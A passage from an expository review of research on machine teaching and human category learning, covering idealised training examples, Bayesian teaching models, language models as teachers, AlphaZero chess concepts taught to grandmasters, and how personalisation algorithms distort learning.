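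Suppose the better of two baseball teams wins 70 per cent of the time, so someone who always backs it is right 70 per cent of the time. Someone who instead recalls three similar games and goes with the majority backs the better team only 78 per cent of the time, and is right 61 per cent of the time. More training doesn't help, because about 30 per cent of the games in memory will still be upsets. But if the better team had won every remembered game, any three would lead that person to back it.

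Giguère and Love therefore predicted that people would learn more from an idealised training set, one that leaves out or corrects the misleading cases. Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013) describes their test, in which participants predicted the winners of Major League baseball games, with feedback. One group received the real results, while the other received results changed so that the higher-ranked team always won. Both groups then predicted further games without feedback. The group trained on the altered results predicted real results significantly better than the other group, and about as well as a computer model built to predict as accurately as possible.

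So a teacher who knows the truth may teach better by misreporting some of it, much as the teacher of the line y = 2x had to give a false value to a learner who penalised steep slopes. But people trained this way can't tell how often the weaker team wins. That would matter to a gambler, or to a doctor who has to name the most likely diagnosis and also judge how likely a tumour is.

A teacher can also idealise a lesson by choosing clear examples, without changing any labels. Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, taught people to classify mammograms as normal or tumorous. One group trained only on images that an earlier group of people had found fairly unambiguous, and the other trained on a representative range. The group trained on clear images was more accurate on a test with several levels of difficulty, but had trouble with images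 very unlike its training images.

This result suggests another explanation for the benefit of easy images in L-WISE. Clear cases may help simply because they leave fewer confusing memories.

### Teaching sets for limited and unlimited memory

In these two studies, the researchers used their own judgement about how to idealise the lesson. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, had a program work out the best lesson from a model of memory. The task was to sort horizontal lines into two categories, which we can call "short" and "long". The model is

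P("long") = L^γ ÷ (L^γ + S^γ)

L is the sum of the line's similarities to the examples labelled "long", plus a constant b for irrelevant memories. S is calculated the same way from the examples labelled "short". In the version of the exemplar model given earlier, b is 0 and γ is 1.

The exponent γ represents how much the learner recalls. The formula describes a learner who recalls examples one at a time, counts each as a vote for its category, and answers once one category is γ votes ahead. A learner with a low γ decides after a few memories, which may be misleading, while one with a very high γ almost always chooses the category with the larger sum.

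Patil and colleagues fitted the model to people's answers in one of Giguère and Love's experiments, which gave a γ of 4.8. To model a learner with practically unlimited memory, they raised γ to 48 and left everything else the same. The program searched for the best set of 20 lines for each learner. The true categories overlapped, so even a perfect learner would get only 78.4 per cent of the test lines right.

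| Teaching set | Position of the examples | Predicted score, limited memory | Predicted score, unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far clumps | One tight group per category, far from the boundary | 75.5% | 78.4% |
| Spread | Spaced evenly outwards from the boundary | 73.9% | 78.4% |
| Near clumps | One tight group per category, close to the boundary | 60.3% | 78.4% |
| Random | Anywhere, with some misleading labels | 66.8% | 73.8% |

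Far clumps are best for the learner with limited memory. For the other learner, the first three sets are equally good, because only the examples nearest the boundary matter and all three sets place those symmetrically.

A learner with limited memory learns poorly from examples clustered near the boundary. Suppose lengths run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and the teacher has shown ten short lines at 0.435 and ten long ones at 0.565. A new line at 0.7 is only slightly more similar to the long examples, so a few remembered examples can easily lead the learner to answer "short". With the fitted values, the learner answers "long" 72 per cent of the time. If the examples are at 0.2 and 0.8 instead, this rises to 93 per cent. A learner with unlimited memory answers correctly more than 99.9 per cent of the time in both cases.

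Patil and colleagues then randomly assigned 600 people to the four sets. Participants classified 20 lines with feedback and 60 without. Those trained on far clumps or spread lines did significantly better on the test than the other two groups. Their lead, calculated roughly from the reported statistics, was about half a standard deviation over the near-clump group and between a quarter and a third over the random-line group. The near-clump group did significantly worse than the random-line group, even though some of the random lines had misleading labels.

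This is clear evidence that optimised examples can teach people less than random ones. GRADE had no random baseline, so it could not show this. A mismatch between similarity spaces is an unlikely cause here, because the lines differed only in length and 97 per cent of participants could tell which of the two lines from the near clumps was longer. The wrong assumption about memory was enough to cause the problem, since a teacher who assumed unlimited memory would have had no reason to avoid the near clumps.

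The model predicted a small advantage for far clumps over spread lines, but the two groups did not differ significantly. Also, when people compared two lines, they saw them side by side, whereas during the lesson they had to remember lengths from one trial to the next. Some of the trouble with near clumps may therefore come from imprecise memories of the lines rather than a limit on how many lines people recall. A teacher would have to allow for either possibility.

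Learners also did well with the spread lines, which helps to reconcile these findings with those on rocks and photographs, where learners did worse if they had seen only a narrow range of each category. A lesson can avoid borderline cases and still cover most of a category. Learners lose little by seeing only a tight clump of lines, because the lines in each category differ in only one respect. They could lose a lot if the examples were tumours, as Hornsby and Love's participants found when they saw unfamiliar kinds of image.

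### Why did the teacher choose this example?

Learners may also draw conclusions from the teacher's choice of examples. Ho, Littman and colleagues illustrate this with even numbers in *Showing versus Doing* (2016). Someone who picks three even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, is as likely to produce 2, 2, 2 as 2, 18, 202. But a helpful teacher would choose 2, 18, 202, because a learner who saw 2, 2, 2 would probably think the concept was "the number 2".

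A learner who expects help can reason backwards from this. If the teacher had meant all even numbers, a more varied set was available, so 2, 2, 2 probably means just 2. Bayesian models of teaching express the two sides as a pair of equations:

P(teacher shows d, given concept h) ∝ P(learner infers h, given d)^α

P(learner infers h, given d) ∝ P(teacher shows d, given h) × P(h)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and P(h) is how likely the learner thought h was beforehand. The constant α sets how strongly the teacher favours the most helpful examples. When α is 0, the teacher chooses at random.

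Suppose a teacher points to a lizard and calls it a "dax". The learner thinks the word is equally likely to mean lizards or animals in general, and the only animals available are the lizard and a dog. A teacher who picks at random from the animals the word covers will always pick the lizard if "dax" means lizards, and will pick it half the time if "dax" means animals. With such a teacher, the learner should be 67 per cent sure that the word means lizards.

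If α is 1, a teacher who anticipates this would show the dog three times out of four to convey "animals". A learner who knows that would be 80 per cent sure of "lizards" after seeing the lizard. Another round of this reasoning raises that to 86 per cent.

Only the learner's belief about the teacher changes, while the similarity space, the example and the label stay the same. This creates a risk for machine teachers. A program may pick the lizard only because its picture is sharp, and the learner may take the choice as a hint.

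### Examples chosen by people and by a Bayesian teacher

In *Teaching Recombinable Motifs Through Simple Examples*, Ham, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested whether a teacher built on these equations chooses examples as well as people do. Their task used necklaces of ten beads in two colours, written here as 0 and 1. The teacher knows three short patterns, or motifs, and makes one necklace that contains all of them. The learner has to work out the motifs from the necklace.

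Suppose the motifs are 000, 11 and 001. The necklaces 0000000111 and 0001100011 both contain all three, but the first would also fit 13 wrong sets of motifs and the second would fit 46. The Bayesian teacher therefore tends to choose the first, which also looks simpler.

In the first experiment, 151 people each made necklaces for 18 sets of motifs. In the second, 295 other people each saw 18 necklaces without knowing where they came from. People had made six of them, the Bayesian model had produced six, and the other six were random choices from all the necklaces that contained the right motifs. For each necklace, participants named the three motifs and then made two new necklaces meant to contain them.

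The table shows the reported regression coefficients as odds ratios, assuming the researchers used the usual logistic scale. A ratio of 2 means the odds of reaching any given level of success were twice as high.

| Comparison | Naming the motifs | Making new necklaces |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian model against random | 1.4 | 1.1 (not significant) |
| People against random | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| People against Bayesian model | 1.4 | 1.3 |

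Human teachers did best on both measures, but their learners still named only about one of the three motifs correctly on average. The learners' new necklaces were usually close to acceptable, needing an average of 0.57 beads changed.

The comparison slightly favours the human teachers, because the model didn't always show its highest-rated necklace. Ham and colleagues set α to match people's choices in the first experiment, then drew the model's necklaces at random according to the resulting probabilities. Always showing the highest-rated necklace might have narrowed the gap between the model and the human teachers.

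The human teachers also took reading order into account, which the model didn't. For the motifs 00, 100 and 101, people tended to make 0010010100, in which the motifs follow one another from the left. The model favored 1000000101, where the motifs are harder to read off in this way. When Ham and colleagues added a preference for left-to-right sequences to the model, it matched the human teachers' choices better than any other version. But they didn't test that version's necklaces on learners, so we don't know whether it would teach as well as people.

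Learners did better with simpler necklaces, whether a person or the model had made them, and people's necklaces were simpler on average than the model's. But a preference for simplicity alone did not explain the teachers' choices. Human teachers seem to have thought about which wrong answers a necklace would suggest and how a learner would interpret it.

It is less clear that the learners thought about the teachers. A simulated learner that treated every necklace as a random choice named 1.17 motifs on average, slightly more than the 0.99 that people managed. In 30 per cent of trials, people named motifs that the necklace did not contain, perhaps because they weren't paying attention. A necklace with few possible wrong interpretations helps any learner, including one who never considers why the teacher chose it.

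### Learners who change during the lesson

A teacher may start with a good model of the learner and have a poor one ten minutes later, because the learner has changed. In the example with the lizard, dog, lime and banana, a learner might begin by giving colour a weight of 0.75 and end by giving that weight to kind. The learner's correlation with a teacher who favours kind would rise from 0.14 to 1 without any change in the teacher.

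The knowledge-tracing models that Kondapaneni and colleagues trained allow for this kind of change. A network turns each image into a list of 16 features, z. The model then predicts the learner's answer at time t from

score for each category = wₜ · z + bₜ

where the weights wₜ and the constant bₜ differ between learners. A recurrent network, which keeps a running summary of a sequence, estimates them afresh at each step from the images the learner has seen, the correct labels and the learner's answers.

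The researchers tested the models on people whose answers they had not used for training. They measured average precision, which is higher when a model gives high probabilities to the answers people choose, and is 1 for perfect predictions. During the final test, the model with changing weights scored 0.77 on butterflies and 0.74 on retinal scans, while a model with the same fixed weights for everyone scored 0.67 on both. On the artificial objects, the fixed model scored 0.64 and the changing model 0.60.

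However, only the recurrent network received the correct label of the image whose answer it was predicting. People often answer correctly, so the label helps predict their answers, and predictions became much worse when the researchers removed it. A teacher knows the correct label, so using it is legitimate. But we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from following each learner's progress.

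Kondapaneni and colleagues also assume that everyone extracts the same 16 features throughout the lesson and changes only how much weight to give them. Their model can represent a feature that a learner suddenly notices as one whose weight used to be zero, but it can't represent a learner who comes to see finer differences within a feature, as a radiologist may over years of practice. It also leaves out forgetting. The researchers did not test these simplifications, which are reasonable for lessons of about ten minutes but matter more for a course that lasts months.

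### Learners who start with a wrong idea

Some learners have a specific misconception. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (Ross and Andreas, 2024) gives examples from fractions. A student who says that ⅕ × ⅖ is ⅖ has kept the common denominator, as in addition. Another student may multiply correctly but add the numerators and denominators separately, so that ½ + ¼ becomes 2/6. Even if both students see the same fractions as alike, the first needs examples of multiplication and the second needs examples of addition.

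Ross and Andreas built a teacher called AToM that tries to find out which misconception a student has. The student guesses each answer before seeing the correct one. AToM works out which type of student would most likely have made those guesses, then chooses the example that should most increase that student's belief in the right rule. With simulated students, it did almost as well as a teacher that knew the student's type from the start. The language model GPT-4 chose better examples than random selection but did worse than AToM.

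They then tested human learners, who had ten minutes to work out what a "mystery machine" did to numbers. For some numbers the machine gave a × x + b, and for others its output was undefined. Before the lesson, a hint from a fictional Dr Smith gave each learner a wrong idea, either about b or about which numbers had an output. Each teacher taught five sessions for each of the 22 combinations of machine and misconception.

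Learners taught by AToM or GPT-4 scored about a third higher than those who saw random examples (0.27 to 0.28 against 0.205, on a measure that rewards early, correct guesses). The gain came entirely from learners who were wrong about which numbers had an output. This makes sense because almost any example with an output can expose a wrong b. But if the machine works for numbers above 2 and the learner thinks it works for numbers above 4, only 3 and 4 reveal the mistake, and a teacher choosing examples at random may take a long time to show either one.

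GPT-4 taught people about as well as AToM did, but it was much worse at identifying their misconceptions. It was right 53 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent, and AToM was right 71 per cent of the time. So GPT-4's success probably had little to do with diagnosis. Ross and Andreas point out that it tended to start with small numbers, which may be easier for people to work with. They also didn't give any human learners a teacher that chose carefully without adapting, so the experiment doesn't show that adapting helped people. (In GRADE, too, people brought expectations to the task that the teacher had not allowed for, when they tiled the grid instead of copying the nearest label.)

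Later language models appear to be better at working out what a simple learner doesn't know. Harootonian, Ho and colleagues tested 12 of them as teachers, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026). A simulated learner moves down a network of points that carry rewards, but knows only some of the links between them. The teacher sees the route the learner took and reveals one link. A good teacher infers that a learner who ignored a valuable route probably didn't know one of its links.

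Most of the language models scored close to the best possible teacher, and a model of this kind of reasoning fit their choices best. Human teachers were more mixed, and some apparently just pointed to links between high rewards. The researchers also asked the teachers, before they chose a link to reveal, to mark three that the learner might not know. In an earlier study, this exercise had improved people's teaching, even after they stopped doing it. The language models marked sensible links, but their teaching did not reliably improve and sometimes got worse.

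These learners always chose the best route they knew, as the teacher had been told to assume. The study shows that language models can often infer missing knowledge when they have an accurate model of the learner. It doesn't test whether they could still do this for a person who forgets links or adds up the rewards wrongly.

### What an alignment score would miss

A teacher's mistake about the learner can change the usual alignment scores only if it involves the distances between items. In the experiment with lines, a teacher that measured length would probably have had an alignment of nearly 1 with the participants, whether it assumed their memory was limited or unlimited. The score would also be the same for a learner who thinks the lizard was chosen deliberately and one who thinks it was an accident. It could easily fail to reflect a misconception about fractions too, since people can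 agree on which fractions are alike and disagree about how to add them.

Changes in attention do alter the distances, so an alignment score can detect them, but only if someone measures the learner's similarity space again during the lesson. The necklaces are a borderline case. Comparing whole necklaces might not reveal that people read them from the left, but comparing how people divide them into parts probably would.

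A teacher can look for the remaining errors by comparing its predictions with the learner's answers, but a wrong prediction doesn't show what caused it. Someone who calls a long line "short" may have recalled the wrong examples or started the lesson with the boundary between short and long in the wrong place.

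## When is it better for the machine to see things differently?

People take lessons to learn distinctions they don't yet make. If a learner's similarity space groups the items wrongly for the task, a machine that copies that space lacks the information to correct the grouping.

Suppose a learner has to separate animals from fruits and can see both kind and colour, but so far attends only to colour. A teacher that also represents images by colour alone puts a green lizard and a lime at the same point. Their different labels then look like a labelling error, so the teacher has no reason to show the two together. Yet they may be the best pair to show, because they could prompt the learner to look for something other than colour. EXPLAIN discards images that its best rule gets wrong, so in a space like this it could discard the examples the learner needs.

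A teacher can take account of how a learner represents things without representing them the same way. It can represent the items by kind, as the task requires, and also store a prediction that this learner will sort them by colour. To choose the lizard and the lime as a pair, it needs both its own features, which separate them, and its learner model, which predicts that the learner will confuse them. GRADE's adaptive teacher works this way. The ordinary GRADE teacher has only its own grid, so any difference from the student is a disadvantage.

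The counter-argument doesn't apply if the learner gives even a small weight to kind, because a teacher with the same weights would still choose the lizard and the lime, as in the earlier example. Copying the learner's space does harm when that space lacks a feature the task needs, or when the teacher has to derive the labels from it.

### Practising the wrong distinction

Many people tell sheep from goats by the wool, which fails when a goat is woolly. The tail is a better guide because it points up on a goat and down on a sheep. Bröker, Love and Dayan (2022), in *When unsupervised training benefits category learning*, use this example to explain why a lifetime of seeing farm animals may not teach someone the difference, since people who look at the wool only get more practice at looking at it.

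They tested the idea with artificial objects. Each had four small appendages and a body that varied smoothly between two shapes. The body caught people's attention, but only the appendages determined the category. In every block of 16 objects, body shape suggested the right answer for ten and the wrong answer for six, which were the equivalent of the woolly goats. Each object appeared for a fifth of a second. When 14 people sorted the objects without feedback, ten went by body shape and one found the real categories.

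In the main experiment, 156 people got feedback for the first three blocks and then continued without it for seven more. By the end, 27 per cent were sorting by the appendages, another 27 per cent by body shape, and the rest followed neither pattern. The table shows how their scores on the six telling objects changed between the third block and the ninth.

| How people sorted at the end | Improved | No change | Got worse |
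|---|---|---|---|
| By the appendages | 60% | 21% | 19% |
| By body shape | 21% | 24% | 55% |

Bröker and colleagues suggest that people without feedback treat their own best guess as the correct label. Two quite different computer models that learned this way produced the same pattern. Practice then strengthens whatever rule the learner already has.

The researchers grouped people by their scores in the last four blocks, which exaggerates the difference between the groups, because anyone whose score rose by chance was more likely to be placed in the successful one. But the groups already differed when the feedback stopped. The people who ended up sorting by the appendages were above chance on the telling objects, and those who ended up sorting by body shape were below it. Early scores also predicted who would improve, though only moderately well.

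Bröker and colleagues use "alignment" to mean the match between a learner's representation and the task, so their results concern task fit. But they show why a teacher might need to represent more than its learner does. Extreme body shapes mostly belonged to objects for which body shape gave the right answer. So a teacher that represented the objects as the learners did and chose the clearest examples would tend to confirm the wrong rule.

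A teacher who sees only the overall score could miss the problem. Someone who always goes by body shape gets ten of the 16 objects right, or about 63 per cent, which looks like partial progress. Suppose a learner's score rises from 80 to 95 per cent on the ordinary objects but falls from 30 to 10 per cent on the telling ones. The overall score rises from 61 to 63 per cent, even though the learner has moved further from the real categories.

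Correct labels alone did not reliably fix this. Of 157 people who got feedback throughout, only 34 per cent learned the categories, though 74 per cent had done so in an earlier, smaller sample. A teacher that showed more of the informative objects might have helped those who did not learn, but nobody chose objects for the learners in this experiment.

### Categories that are scattered for the learner

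Geologists group rocks by how they formed, which a novice can't see. Granite and rhyolite are both igneous, but granite has coarse crystals because it cooled slowly underground, while rhyolite is fine-grained because it cooled quickly at the surface. The work on the rock feature space showed that rocks from each of the three broad families are scattered across novices' similarity space.

In 2017, Nosofsky and colleagues tested how best to teach families like these. They selected three types of rock from each family in two ways. In the compact version, types from the same family looked alike. In the dispersed version, they looked different from one another, and each resembled types from the other two families. Some people learned only the family names, while others learned the family and the type together, as in "igneous-granite". When the families were compact, people classified rocks into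 families better if they had learned only the family names, but learning the types as well worked better when the families were dispersed.

In an idealised version of the dispersed case, the nine rock types form three look-alike groups, each with one igneous, one metamorphic and one sedimentary type. In a space that groups rocks by origin, one example of each origin is enough. But if those three examples come from different look-alike groups, a nearest-neighbour novice, who copies the label of the most similar-looking example, gives every rock in a group the same label. The novice then gets only three of the nine types right, which is no better than guessing. This novice needs nine examples, one of each type, but a teacher with an expert's space would stop after three unless it also had a model of the novice.

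Type names may help for a similar reason. They encourage people to learn several small groups instead of looking for one visible feature that all igneous rocks share.

The evidence is weaker for rocks as students normally meet them. Nosofsky, Slaughter and McDaniel (2019), in *Learning hierarchically organized science categories*, point out that the 2017 study used types chosen to make the families unusually compact or dispersed. Its double labels also gave too much credit, because someone who recognised granite could choose "igneous-granite" without having learned that granite is igneous.

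They also describe experiments in which Miyatsu, Nosofsky and McDaniel used a more representative set of rocks, and people who learned only the family names classified rocks into families better than people who learned the types. But in one of these experiments, people who had learned the types could name a type's family only 76 per cent of the time. If they recognised the type of 80 per cent of the rocks, they would get from the type to the right family for only about 61 per cent of them. Learning the type names may have helped people recognise rocks, but mistakes about which family a type belonged to may have cancelled the benefit.

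Nosofsky, Slaughter and McDaniel therefore had people practise both steps. On most trials, participants chose the family, then the type, and got feedback on each. Each person learned 15 of 30 common types. These participants classified rocks into families as well as people who had practised only the family names, and they knew far more about which types belonged to which family. So with a realistic set of rocks, learning the types didn't improve family classification, but didn't harm it either when people had enough practice.

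In a study by Noh and colleagues that the 2019 article describes, however, people learned to tell venomous snakes from non-venomous ones better when they didn't also have to learn the species. Venomous snakes tend to have arrow-shaped heads, so learners can mostly rely on that one visible feature. Whether learning extra names helps seems to depend on how the categories are arranged in the learner's mental representation. A teacher therefore has to know that representation even when it is a poor guide to the subject.

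### Do better students represent a subject as experts do?

If a learner's space fits the task badly, a good course should change it, perhaps towards an expert's. In *Neural alignment predicts learning outcomes in students*, Meshulam, Hasenfratz and colleagues (2021) looked for signs of this in 20 students taking an introductory computer science course at Princeton. The students watched 197 minutes of lecture videos in a brain scanner over the semester. At the end they watched short recaps and answered 16 exam questions aloud, also in the scanner. Graduate students in computer science, who served as the experts, did only this last session.

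All 20 students scored zero on the exam at the start. When they took the same exam at the end, they scored between 22 and 76 out of 100.

The researchers measured how closely each student's pattern of activity in several brain regions matched the average pattern of the other students or of the experts, and correlated that match with exam scores. The lecture figures in the table compare students with one another. The other figures compare questions within each student, and the last two columns concern how the patterns for different topics related to each other. "n.s." means not significant.

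| Brain region | Match with classmates during lectures | Match with experts on the same question | Match with classmates on relations between topics | Match with experts on relations between topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hippocampus | 0.75 | −0.06 (n.s.) | 0.13 | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Angular gyrus | 0.62 | 0.10 (n.s.) | 0.17 | −0.03 (n.s.) |
| Precuneus | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.03 (n.s.) | −0.06 (n.s.) |
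| Anterior cingulate | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Posterior superior temporal gyrus | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.05 (n.s.) |

The strongest correlations are with classmates, during the lectures. With 20 students, even the highest is imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.46 to 0.90. Attention could explain part of this correlation, since students who follow a video closely will respond to it in similar ways. Early visual and auditory areas, which process what people see and hear, also showed significant correlations of 0.41 and 0.46.

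The match with experts on individual questions is closer to the idea of learning to think like an expert. In three brain regions, students tended to answer a question better when their activity looked more like the experts'. These correlations are small, and the shared activity may partly reflect people saying similar things, since good answers resemble one another.

The relations between topics are the nearest equivalent here to a similarity space. By that measure, students did better where they resembled their classmates, but resembling the experts made no detectable difference. On the exam questions, though, students closer to their classmates were also closer to the experts, with correlations of 0.37 to 0.81 across all the regions tested. Meshulam and colleagues could not measure whether anyone had become more like the experts during the course, because the experts were scanned only at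 the end and the students had no comparable scan at the start.

### Chess concepts that people lack

A machine that outperforms every human expert may make useful distinctions that no person makes. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such distinctions and teach them to grandmasters.

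They represented a concept as a direction v in the network's internal space. At each position, the program searches through possible continuations and prefers one of them. The researchers looked for the simplest non-zero v that separates the preferred continuation from a weaker one:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

Here z⁺ₜ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is its activity at the same step of the weaker one. The norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small favours concepts that involve few units. For concepts that a plan avoids, the inequality is reversed. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves.

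Most of the resulting directions were useless for teaching, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the teacher in fewer than one in five of the concept's positions. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. In the examples they report, training on a concept's own positions helped the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

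The researchers also filtered for novelty, keeping a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games than on games between people. This removed a further 27.1 per cent, so about 17 out of 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. Because both sets of games went through AlphaZero's own network, the novelty score measures what is rare in human play as AlphaZero represents it, not alignment with any person's similarity space.

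Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles and tried new puzzles from the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
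| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | 9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | 22 |

(The article gives the fourth gain as 6 per cent, but the counts make it about 9 points.)

One puzzle shows the kind of thing they had to learn. A grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. In AlphaZero's line, White first moved the bishop to another square, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and only then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough that White could later give up the queen for two less valuable pieces.

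The study describes no untaught control group, so the players could have improved through practice. The researchers did assign puzzles to the two tests at random, which guards against one set being deliberately easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for stranger moves in general. A useful comparison would be a group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions, as one of the student networks did.

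The players improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two. The article reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because with these counts it must be at least about 0.32. At 0.32, the gain would still be more than twice the standard error, so the improvement is probably real, even if its cause is uncertain.

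The selection process suggests how a teacher might use a difference between how it and the learner represent things. The process first selected ideas that were rare in human games, then kept those that a weaker player could learn from examples. However, the weaker player was another version of AlphaZero, so the filter couldn't show which ideas would suit people. World champions may also be able to learn from examples that an ordinary player wouldn't understand.

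Some layers of a network may represent things more as people do than others. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In deeper layers, which contribute more to its strong play, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. A teacher might therefore use early layers to predict what a learner will notice and deeper ones to decide what is worth teaching, though the study didn't test this.

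### The U-shaped result for networks

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared how well 491 image networks learned categories from a few labelled examples. The networks that agreed most with people and those that agreed least both tended to learn better than those in between. This may seem to favour teachers that differ greatly from people, but the study tested the networks as learners.

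Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this shape from information theory. A simple case gives the intuition. Suppose we ask a network and a person many questions such as "Is the dog more like the lizard or the banana?", and they agree on a share p of them. If each answer is equally common, the network's answer provides this much information about the person's, in bits:

information = 1 + p × log₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

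When p is 0.9, this is 0.53 bits. When p is 0.5, it is zero, because the network's answers are unrelated to the person's. When p is 0.1, it is 0.53 bits again, because anyone who knows the network is usually wrong can reverse its answers.

This doesn't carry over directly to machine teaching, because in that study the network was the learner. A network that learns from labels can adjust its answers to suit its own space, however odd, but a person taught by that network has to generalise in a human space. The mismatch between the two spaces is therefore useful only if the teaching program has a learner model that corrects for it.

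Networks with low alignment may also learn well for other reasons, such as having features that happen to fit the test categories. The 491 networks differed in more than alignment, so the curve can't show what would happen if someone made a particular network less human-like.

The experiment with people in GRADE doesn't show whether human learning follows a similar curve. Its random swaps produced no teachers whose spaces were systematically opposed to the learner's, so it could not have detected an upturn among such teachers.

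### Lessons fitted too closely to the learner

A program can also follow a learner's habits so closely that it stops showing what the learner overlooks. Bahg, Sloutsky and Turner tested this in *Algorithmic personalization of information can cause inaccurate generalization and overconfidence*, using eight categories of invented aliens. Participants clicked on boxes to reveal each alien's six features, such as brightness and curvature.

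The program estimated how likely each person was to look at each feature:

estimate = (1 + times revealed) ÷ (2 + trials so far)

Someone who had revealed brightness on eight of the first ten trials would get an estimate of 0.75 for brightness. From these estimates, the program predicted how many features the person would reveal on each of 32 aliens. It kept the 12 aliens with the highest predictions and drew the next one from these, favouring those near the top. It worked like a video site that recommends the clips people are most likely to watch, and it did not factor in whether the person was learning the categories.

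The lesson lasted 128 trials. Some people saw aliens chosen by one of three versions of this program, while others chose which categories to study. A control group saw every category equally often and had to reveal all six features. The researchers recruited 343 people and analysed data from 200 of them, according to *Personalization algorithms create an illusion of competence, study finds* (Dolan, 2025).

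People in the personalised groups saw a narrower range of categories, looked at fewer features and confused the categories more on the test. Bahg and colleagues compared these groups with the control group using Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are if the groups differ than if they don't. When the analysis took into account which categories people mixed up, the factors were between 4 and 11 for categories arranged in a ring and between 6 and 30 for categories in no regular arrangement. The evidence was weaker for simple accuracy, with factors from about 1.4 to 10.

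A third arrangement showed no such harm, but even the control group kept confusing neighbouring categories there, so the task may have been too hard to reveal a difference.

It is less clear whether the program changed how people represented the aliens. Participants also judged whether pairs of aliens came from the same category, and the researchers used the answers to build a similarity space. They compared this space with the true arrangement of the categories using the RV coefficient, which equals linear CKA for centred data. Most comparisons were inconclusive, and one favoured no difference between a personalised group and the control group. People can evidently learn the wrong labels without a detectable change in this kind of score.

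The personalised groups also often felt sure of wrong answers about categories they had rarely or never seen. The Debrief's *Personalization Algorithms Are Quietly Changing How Your Brain Learns, New Study Warns* reports that they usually put aliens from unseen categories into familiar categories. Bahg, Day and colleagues suggest a possible reason in an earlier conference abstract, *The effects of personalization on category learning*. If people assume that the features they haven't looked at resemble the ones they have, an unfamiliar alien will seem more familiar than it is.

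The people who chose their own categories looked at the features fairly evenly, and their test results gave no good evidence of harm compared with the control group. So being free to skip features doesn't seem to be enough to cause the problem. The personalised groups both saw fewer categories and looked at fewer features, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

Unlike this program, a machine teacher designed to reduce errors across all categories would have a reason to show the neglected ones. But it would have to test the learner on them to find those errors. If it relied on the learner's confidence instead, it might skip the categories the learner knew least about.
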